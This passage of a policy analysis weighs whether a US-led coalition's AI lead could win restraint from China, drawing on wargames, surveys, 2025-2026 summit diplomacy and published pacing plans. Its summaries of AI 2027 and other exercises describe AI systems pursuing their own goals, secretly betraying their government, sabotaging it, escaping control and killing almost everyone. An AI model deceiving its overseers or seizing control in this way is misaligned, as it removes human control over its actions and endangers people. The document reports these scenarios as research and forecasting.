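A wider break in the chip supply would hurt China more, however. Of every $1,000 spent in China on final goods and services, $15.20 goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States, according to Stewart. This dependence gives the coalition some leverage if it acts together, but it also gives Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply chain before the coalition does so.

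The coalition has been fairly united in denying China the best chipmaking machines, but the United States has been inconsistent about chips. It was loosening its rules on the H200 chip while its allies kept their restrictions on equipment. Allied governments may be less willing to give up sales to China if American companies are winning new ones.

Keeping other countries loyal may be harder still. Amodei wanted the coalition to attract them with the benefits of AI, but they can already download Chinese models that are only a few months behind. The House Homeland Security Committee found that even businesses in the United States are widely adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

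### A lead of six months and a lead of eighteen

An invented example shows how quickly a deal could use up a lead. Suppose talks take six months. The coalition keeps working at full speed, but leaks shorten its lead by one month. Setting up inspections takes another six months, during which the coalition works at half speed to show good faith and avoid accidents. China continues at full speed, so the lead shrinks by three months, and leaks shorten it by one more. Both sides then agree to stop for six months to work on safety.

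| Stage | Starting with a lead of 6 months | Starting with a lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| After the talks | 5 months ahead | 17 months ahead |
| After inspectors are in place | 1 month ahead | 13 months ahead |
| After a pause that China keeps | 1 month ahead | 13 months ahead |
| After a pause that China secretly breaks | 5 months behind | 7 months ahead |

To stay ahead even if China cheats throughout the pause, the coalition has to start with a lead of more than 11 months, longer than any of the estimates above. Good inspections can make up for a shorter lead. If inspectors caught the cheating after two months, a lead of more than seven months would be enough, and a few of the estimates reach that.

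The assumed timetable is optimistic. The Iran nuclear deal took about 20 months to negotiate after an interim agreement in November 2013, and inspectors needed another six months to confirm the first steps. If leaks continued at the same rate through 20 months of talks, the coalition would need to start more than 13 months ahead to stay ahead. However, China might catch up more slowly once it had nothing new to copy, as it would in Gan's model. The strategy also depends on a decisive lead, so merely staying ahead is a low standard.

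### What the numbers imply under each error

If China would have accepted limits, the thin lead makes the first error more harmful. To make an offer that Beijing might have accepted at the start, the coalition would have to race until its lead was perhaps three times as long as it is now, which is longer than any recent lead. A close race also gives both sides a reason to stop, as Goldstein and Salib argued.

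If China is determined to race, a thin lead makes the second error more dangerous too. If Washington paused or relaxed its controls while China pressed on, it could lose its advantage within months and might not notice in time.

A thin lead damages the entente strategy most if China is racing. A determined China will stop only if it thinks it can't catch up. Chinese companies that are three to eight months behind can expect to match today's public American models within a year, so Beijing has little reason to accept the later offer. The coalition would also have only a few months to work on safety before China overtook it.

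The compute gap is a better basis for bargaining. Chinese executives already complain publicly about a chip shortage, so Washington would not need to reveal a secret model to convince Beijing that the gap is real. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably need 10 to 15 years to catch up, which would leave plenty of time for talks if the coalition kept its controls.

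## What exercises, scenarios and survey experiments add

The value of a lead in a negotiation depends partly on how people on both sides behave once one side has it. No government has yet offered a rival this kind of AI bargain, so researchers have asked people to act out parts of the situation in games or react to them in surveys. No published exercise appears to have tested the later offer itself, in which a coalition secures a decisive lead and then proposes a deal to China. The closest exercises cover the race beforehand or the debate in Washington about what to do.

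### Games with a Chinese team

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about the race to build very powerful AI. Some players act for the American and Chinese governments, and others run companies such as Microsoft or Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experiences of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. International agreements recurred in the games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity proved critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of the race. A coalition planning to make its offer at a particular moment would have to allow for both.

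The experiences of people who run games are useful for spotting patterns but not for estimating how often a deal holds, because facilitators probably remember a dramatic betrayal better than a treaty that everyone quietly kept.

The AI Futures Project runs a game in which players represent governments, AI companies and safety researchers. Another player controls the AI systems, whose goals are drawn at random and may differ from what their developers wanted. One player has described two of these games, which started from nearly opposite assumptions.

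In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected the real one to be. It proposed an international pause, China accepted, and the pause worked. The United States could otherwise have kept going and would probably have won, so China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States.

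In the second game, China was the competent and worried government, and it considered both a loss of control and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to behave. China could work on safety and try to close the compute gap, but it had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and didn't want to stop, and the AI systems won easily.

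The first game supports the proponents' belief that a lead gives the United States leverage. But the Americans used their leverage to get a pause during the race, which is closer to an early agreement proposed by the stronger side than to the offer the strategy would make later. The second game illustrates the first error, and it went as Goldstein and Salib's footrace would imply for a country that is far ahead.

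However, two games described by one player are only anecdotal evidence. The organisers had also decided beforehand how worried each government would be, which largely determined the outcome. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to act. Others involved thought China might have done better by pressing for a deal earlier and more aggressively.

A single game can still reveal a consequence that planners have missed. In the second game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. A month of chip production in Taiwan then made up a much larger share of what was left, so the island became more valuable. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat of sabotage to restrain both countries, but carrying out that threat on a large scale might also make a war over Taiwan more likely.

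### RAND's exercises for American officials

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises have no Chinese team. For each two-hour exercise, RAND chooses 10 to 16 players for their careers and knowledge, and they usually play senior officials advising the US president. The players respond to a crisis, learn of a second development and respond again, while notetakers record the discussion. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

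In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six sessions of Two Moonshots, the scenario most relevant to the entente strategy. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and wants the government's support.

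Players who worried most about falling behind recommended slowing China down or speeding up American development. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an "entente" with China, here meaning an understanding between the two countries rather than a coalition against China.

The players all had the same reports about China but disagreed over how dangerous AI was and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. This suggests that even perfect knowledge of Chinese intentions would not end the argument in Washington. It also suggests how the second error could arise, since some players wanted an understanding with China even though, according to their own intelligence, it had just begun a sprint. They might have been right, but nobody played China, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would have responded.

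A different scenario shows how an American government could misread China. In a second report with the same main title, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, which starts with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

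Officials who already believed that China was determined to race might well blame Beijing for an attack like this, and could then retaliate just when the two governments most needed to work together. The attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei described makes this scenario more plausible. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly. A method that Beijing also trusted would be even more useful.

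Players in these exercises are eventually briefed on what has happened, but real officials may never be. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if nobody can observe its arrival. The later offer belongs somewhere in the middle two phases, so a coalition might not recognise the right moment to make it.

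### The bargain in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors at AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a story about how superintelligence might arrive, written after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, an American company leads and a Chinese rival, helped by stolen model weights, follows a few months behind. The story splits into two endings, both of which include a bargain between the United States and China.

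In the ending where the race continues, the bargain comes in 2029, after both countries have superintelligent AI and armies of robots. On the advice of their AI systems, the two governments agree to replace those systems with a single new one that the existing systems design together. Factories in both countries make tamper-evident chips that can run only the new system, and each side sends people to watch the other's factories and data centres. As the new chips replace the old ones, both governments lose the means to start racing again.

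This would solve the commitment problem, because neither side would have to trust the other's future leaders. It is a joint version of Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantee, in which a state makes itself unable to break its promise. But in the story, neither country's AI shares its government's goals, and the governments can check each other's hardware but not the AI running on it. The two systems design their successor to serve their own goals, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

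The other ending is closer to the entente strategy. The United States pools its companies' compute, uses part of its lead to make its AI safer and stays ahead. The bargain comes in July 2028, but China's AI, which is not loyal to the Chinese government, secretly betrays that government to the Americans in exchange for resources of its own. Around 2030, protests spread across China, the AI sabotages the government's attempts to suppress them, and the Party loses power.

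*AI 2027* presents this as the better ending, and it is better for most people in the story. But it is close to the outcome that the later offer already gives the Party reason to fear. A Chinese official who read *AI 2027* as a guide to American thinking would have little reason to sign the deal.

The scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but its details make it seem more likely than it is. A story with ten uncertain steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true as written. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* instead opens with a four-way race in early 2027, so any bargain would have to satisfy more parties.

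### Hostile language and support for a deal

A coalition that wants to offer China a deal will eventually have to defend the deal to its own voters. The entente strategy could make this harder, because its proponents justify the lead by describing China as a threat.

In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objected to the language of Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, including "authoritarian" and "grave danger". He doubted that Beijing would negotiate after hearing it. The letter also mentions an unnamed study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public more resistant to cooperating with them.

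The study is probably Ghosn and Bayram's *The cost of dehumanization* (2025), a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants read about a politician who wanted to cooperate with an adversary for national security. In some versions the politician had earlier used dehumanising language about that country, and the politician's party also varied. Participants were more likely to oppose cooperation after the dehumanising language, especially when a Republican had used it.

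Ghosn and Bayram suggest three reasons why an enemy image is hard to change. People who hold one notice whatever fits it and overlook the rest. They distrust the enemy's motives, so they attribute even friendly behaviour to circumstances. And the image makes their own side look good, so giving it up is unpleasant.

The experiment is less damaging to Amodei than the letter implies. Ghosn and Bayram distinguish dehumanising language from calling a country a competitor or an adversary, and "authoritarian" describes a form of government. But the boundary is fairly loose, since their examples include Reagan's "evil empire" and a Republican speaker of the House calling the Iran nuclear agreement a "deal with the devil". Reagan later signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union, which suggests that politicians can overcome the effect.

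Less extreme language can change opinions too. Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, showed Americans real messages about security threats from China and randomly varied whether the messages came from the Biden or the Trump administration. Support for an assertive foreign policy rose by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, whichever administration the message came from.

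A voter can favour a strong military and still want an arms control treaty, so this doesn't show that warnings about China reduce support for mutual limits. But together, the two experiments suggest that such warnings could help the coalition win support for building a lead and, if they became dehumanising, could reduce support for the deal that the lead was supposed to produce.

### What the two publics want

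*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a survey in several countries to measure which features of AI regulation people prefer. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States, which would both have to sign an early agreement, are therefore among the surveyed countries where the public is least enthusiastic about international rules.

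That may matter less than it seems. Respondents could take "international regulation" to mean a global body with authority over domestic companies, and those who dislike that idea might accept a treaty with one rival that their own government enforced. Chinese answers may also partly reflect trust in the government, or caution about appearing to criticise it. The Party also has much more freedom than an American president to sign an unpopular treaty.

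People who considered AI riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation, while people with a more internationalist outlook more strongly preferred international rules. Convincing the public that AI is dangerous might therefore build support for stricter rules at home but add little support for an agreement with China.

### How to test the later offer

Researchers could run games that use random assignment, as survey experiments do. Before each game, they could randomly tell the Chinese team either that it would accept mutual limits or that it was determined to race, and keep this from the American team. They could also randomly decide whether the Americans proposed limits at the start or built a lead first. This would show how often American players misjudged the Chinese team and how much each kind of mistake hurt them.

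Comparing early agreements with later offers would take many more games than anyone has run. Suppose early agreements held in 60% of games and later offers in 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 40 games of each type. Testing this separately for a willing China and a determined one would take about 160 games, three times as many as in RAND's series. With six runs, a type of deal that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 39%.

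Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but they may not play like people. When researchers gave human experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, their responses were broadly similar but often differed in specific actions. Newer models may imitate experts better.

Retired Chinese officials would be more informative players than Americans in the Chinese role, since they know how the Party makes decisions and which phrases in an offer would offend it. But the researchers would still tell them whether China was willing to accept limits, so even a perfect experiment could not reveal whether the real leadership is willing.

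## What the talks of 2025 and 2026 have shown

Trump and Xi also met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and the United States was ahead in models and chips throughout. In that time the two governments created a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. According to Washington, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government publicly proposed slowing AI development.

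### From Busan to Beijing

The two governments had made a little progress before 2025. Their officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their accounts of the meeting.

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Xi named it as one area for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the resulting trade deal began with fentanyl, rare earths, Chinese retaliation against American chip companies and access to China's market.

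In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by this. Beijing was promoting a doctrine, while Washington emphasized deals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) stressed stability for businesses and consumers, and the Chinese commitments covered soybeans, energy and aircraft, according to Asia Times.

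A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argued that the meeting had helped make talks on AI more pragmatic, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, published at Stanford University, were unsure how promising the new channels for dialogue were.

By late July the two governments were planning formal AI talks. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington in September. The talks on intellectual property would presumably cover distillation, so the Americans had a commercial reason to talk as well as a safety one.

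### The September agreement

The first AI talks took place in New York shortly before Xi's visit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

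The AI talks were easy to start through the trade talks, because the two men were already meeting. But this also tied AI to tariffs, so a quarrel over trade could now interrupt the AI talks.

Xi made a broader appeal at the White House on 24 September. He said the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He also wanted them to prevent misuse jointly and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Part of his appeal was a complaint about American export controls, which are a way of guarding against China.

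Each government published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the American wording, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
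| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Limits on AI development | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American title doesn't mean the talks are about AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is minor, but it shows how easily the two governments can give different accounts of the same conversation.

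The Chinese text lists the AI agreement seventh of eight items, just before the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The text also says that the two countries' militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that Trump had also said beating China was the main thing that mattered in the AI race. Kratsios, his science adviser, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

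This is what Goldstein and Salib's footrace analogy would predict, since a runner who is ahead has less reason to call off the race. But the lead may not fully explain it. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and someone who doesn't see the danger might reject limits even without a lead to protect.

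Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

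Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A hotline can therefore come shortly before an arms control agreement or many years before one.

The AI channel could still prevent a war. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a call to Beijing might have helped the American players identify the attacker, though it would not have settled who was responsible, because a guilty government could deny it. The channel also works only if officials accept calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

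### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. But he said they should have no illusions about their differences.

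Exchanging testing methods would be more useful than exchanging views, and could be a step towards the mutual recognition of safety evaluations that Zhou Bowen proposed in March. But such an exchange would not commit either government to stopping a model that failed the tests.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Domestic politics may have influenced the timing, since the restrictions came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying at Nvidia. Beijing called the allegations a smear.

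Xi went ahead with the hour-long meeting in Shenzhen. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told him that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump meant this as a compliment, but it offers little assurance about the next American president.

The following day, Bessent announced the most specific AI commitment of the year. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains at least two versions of the promise, one covering any military decision and the other only the launch of major operations. The second would allow a commander to approve an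 attack and let AI choose all the targets.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention a military agreement. After the Lima meeting in 2024, by contrast, both governments confirmed the promise on nuclear weapons. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but Beijing could still deny it.

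Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell from looking at a weapon whether a person will approve its use. It also leaves both countries free to build AI of any capability.

It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue met in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Xinhua's account mentions no separate session, and neither government appears to have published the results of one. China's commerce ministry did announce the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which the two countries created after the May summit. The board met by video on 13 November.

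Trade may be easier to negotiate than AI. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that both sides might want to start with something like agriculture, show results and build trust before they tackle AI and chips. Qiushi's essay recommended a similar order.

### What the talks reveal about the two errors

China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI and to report some incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become, how much compute its companies may use or how fast they may work. If they discussed such limits privately, they have not disclosed it.

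Agreeing to talk is weak evidence that China is willing to accept limits, because a China determined to race would probably talk too. It would learn about American plans and might get some relief from export controls. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is willing, as in the earlier example, and that China would agree to talks 95% of the time if it were willing and 80% of the time if it were determined to race. If China agrees to talk, the official's estimate should rise only to about 34%.

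A specific offer of limits would reveal much more. If a willing China accepted such an offer 60% of the time and a determined one only 6% of the time, acceptance would raise the estimated chance that China is willing from 30% to about 81%, past the earlier threshold of about 40%. Refusal would lower it to about 15%. These numbers are invented, and a willing China might refuse an offer because its terms were bad. But an official who starts at 30% has good reason to make the offer, since either answer could be useful.

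The American side has instead acted as though it already knew the answer. Bessent, who led the first AI talks in September, said that month that the Chinese would not pause. If he was wrong, the United States is already making the first error, and the talks have not revealed it.

Xi has not proposed limits either, though he has had several opportunities. This is slight evidence that he doesn't badly want them. But he might see no point in proposing limits that Trump had publicly said he was reluctant to accept, and the weaker side in a race may fear that asking for a pause will make it look desperate.

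The second error is less evident. Washington has not slowed its companies for the sake of the talks, and in November it tightened its chip controls. Trump had loosened the controls the previous December, but in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue rather than Chinese restraint. If Beijing is using the talks to gain time, it has gained very little. The danger would grow if Washington began relaxing controls to keep the talks going.

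The November meeting also shows that new restrictions do not always end talks. The Soviet government at first refused to negotiate after NATO announced its missiles in 1979, but Xi met Trump three days after the Commerce Department acted. However, no one had yet asked Xi for a major concession in the AI talks, so continuing them was easy.

### Why Beijing came to the table

Proponents of the entente strategy can read these events as a success for American strength. The United States had far more compute, and Beijing joined a dialogue whose incident channel Washington had proposed. In November, Bessent still described the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this reading, a larger lead would get Beijing to agree to more.

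But in Busan, almost nine months before the news of formal talks, Xi was already suggesting cooperation on AI. China had also accepted the promise on nuclear weapons in Lima, when the lag of open-weight models was near its peak. By mid-2026 the gap in models had shrunk to a few months, yet Beijing agreed to more. If the length of the lead mattered most, Beijing would more likely have agreed to less as the gap shrank. The gap in compute was large both times, so it could still have influenced Beijing.

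Chinese state media and commentators instead say that Washington asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. This account is flattering to Beijing but not absurd, since a narrower lead gives the leading country more reason to negotiate, and the Americans did propose the alert system.

The other main reading is that both governments were frightened. In the weeks before the September summit, prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation, and both governments also had the attack by OpenAI's agents to worry about. Two governments might want an incident channel if they feared accidents more than each other, and both also spoke of keeping humans in control. If this reading is right, waiting for a larger lead would gain little, and another serious incident might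 do more to bring about limits than another year of export controls.

Alarm does not easily explain some of the timing, since the governments were planning the dialogue by July, before September's calls for regulation. It also does not easily explain why Trump agreed to the channel while dismissing the larger danger. His officials may have been more worried than he was.

Trade could explain much of what happened without either reading. Both leaders wanted to extend their tariff truce and needed results from the summit, and adding a dialogue on AI required little of them. The dialogue's place within the trade consultations is consistent with this explanation.

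One sequence of events can't separate these causes because they were all present together. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, showed Beijing that it was behind and also gave it a reason to be afraid. If Chinese officials became more interested in talks afterwards, either cause could explain it. To separate them, we would need to know how Beijing would have acted if China had built the same model, or if America had held a large lead without any frightening incidents, and we can't observe either case.

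Future events may help show why Beijing is taking part in the AI talks. If a Chinese company caught up and Beijing lost interest in the dialogue, the lead would look more important. If Beijing offered to open its data centres after a serious accident, while the gap stayed the same, alarm would be the better explanation. If the talks lapsed when the tariff truce expired, trade would probably be the reason they had lasted. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

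## Published plans that build a lead while offering restraint

Neither government has publicly offered the other limits on AI development, but researchers, company executives and commentators have published plans for doing so. Most are hedged strategies, which keep an offer of restraint open while protecting the lead. The plans differ widely in how much they would tell Beijing about the terms. NATO set out the terms of its 1979 offer to the Soviet Union fairly clearly.

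### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September 2026, two years after he proposed the entente strategy, Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI models grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says he does not want to halt training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

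- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

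Under Amodei's 2024 strategy, China would accept a bargain only after the coalition had isolated it. His new plan would allow talks to start while the American lead was still only a few months, but it is vaguer about what China would get. In 2024 he proposed offering China all the benefits of AI, while the third step of the new plan offers only coordination.

Amodei also wants to keep holding China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). If China refuses to coordinate, the democracies can still slow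 down, but only by the length of their lead.

In the November sequel, Amodei proposed five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier. He called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wanted safety talks with China while the United States kept its export controls.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. According to Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic has started with 14 days and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

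Lifland estimates that if the 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland considers all these estimates very uncertain.

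A two-month delay would use up between a quarter and two-thirds of a three-to-eight-month lead if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. They might slow down, though, since they would have fewer American advances to copy.

In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it was global and verifiable and included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. If he thinks nobody can meet that condition, this is consistent with his calling a pause infeasible. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that he doubted a joint halt could last and preferred a broader set of measures, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation.

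Amodei's condition protects well against the second error, because a determined China would get no unilateral pause to exploit and the controls would stay in place. It protects less against the first. A willing China would learn that Amodei might support a joint pause, but not what the two countries would freeze, how they would check it, or what would then happen to the controls. Amodei is also a company executive, so his position is not a U.S. offer unless Washington adopts it.

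### The replies from Beijing

China's government responded to the September essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook. The commerce ministry took it as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

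Chinese commentators focused on the combination of cooperation and chip controls. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst quoted in People's Daily, found it contradictory to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models.

Some American critics were also suspicious of Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race leads to bad outcomes, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt an offer of restraint from the company that would benefit most if everyone stayed where they were.

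If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier AI safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to the Associated Press. Amodei doesn't answer this question in his published plan.

The replies are still weak evidence that China would reject mutual limits. Beijing was responding to a demand for tighter controls, which it would have disliked under any of the three readings of its intentions. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026, Carnegie Endowment), Singer thinks the rejection probably reflects the current rivalry rather than a permanent position, and that Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Ten days after the foreign ministry's remarks, Xi agreed in Washington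 to a dialogue on AI.

### Threatening to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a plan that gives Beijing more reason to accept. In 2025, they had argued that China's recent advances in AI made collaboration more rational than racing. They now argue that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that to bring about a mutual deal, Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling", or restricting what China's AI industry can get from abroad. In their subtitle, they call this trading throttling for pacing.

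Some invented numbers show why both parts of the argument matter. Suppose the Chinese leadership values its options as follows.

| China's choice | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Race with its present access to foreign technology | 50 |
| Accept equal limits and avoid throttling | 45 |
| Race while the United States throttles it | 30 |
| Accept limits that keep it permanently second | 25 |

Without a threat of throttling, China prefers racing to either deal, whether equal limits or permanent second place. If it expects throttling, equal limits become its best choice, but it still rejects permanent second place. The threat works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. If Washington kept throttling after signing a deal, and this reduced the value of equal limits to China from 45 to 25, China would go back to racing.

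The threat also has to be believable. The Trump administration has loosened and tightened chip controls within a year, so Beijing might doubt that throttling would last or that a promise to lift it would hold. China can also retaliate, as it did when it blocked Nexperia's exports during its dispute with the Netherlands.

This plan offers a willing China more than Amodei's does, so it does more to avoid the first error. But a harsh threat might convince some Chinese leaders that the Americans meant to contain them whatever they signed. A determined China would refuse, and Washington would then carry out the threat and end up with much the same policy as the entente strategy. American politicians may be the greater obstacle, because they might not accept a deal that gave China a real chance to catch up. Friedman raised the same objection to an early agreement.

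### Pausing before the talks

Lifland would have the United States move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Communist Party seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. It would also look for ways to slow China down.

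Beijing would learn more from this plan than from Amodei's about what would follow a refusal, and a pause is a stronger signal than a speech because it gives up some of the lead. This would probably be the best of these plans for discovering that China was willing. It is also the most exposed to the second error. American officials would have to decide when the Party had shown it was determined, and a determined China would have good reason to keep talking for as long as the pause lasted. In Gan's model, where four-fifths of the rival's progress comes from copying, a leader three to eight months ahead could stop for about 6 to 16 months before China caught up. A fixed deadline for the talks would therefore greatly reduce the risk.

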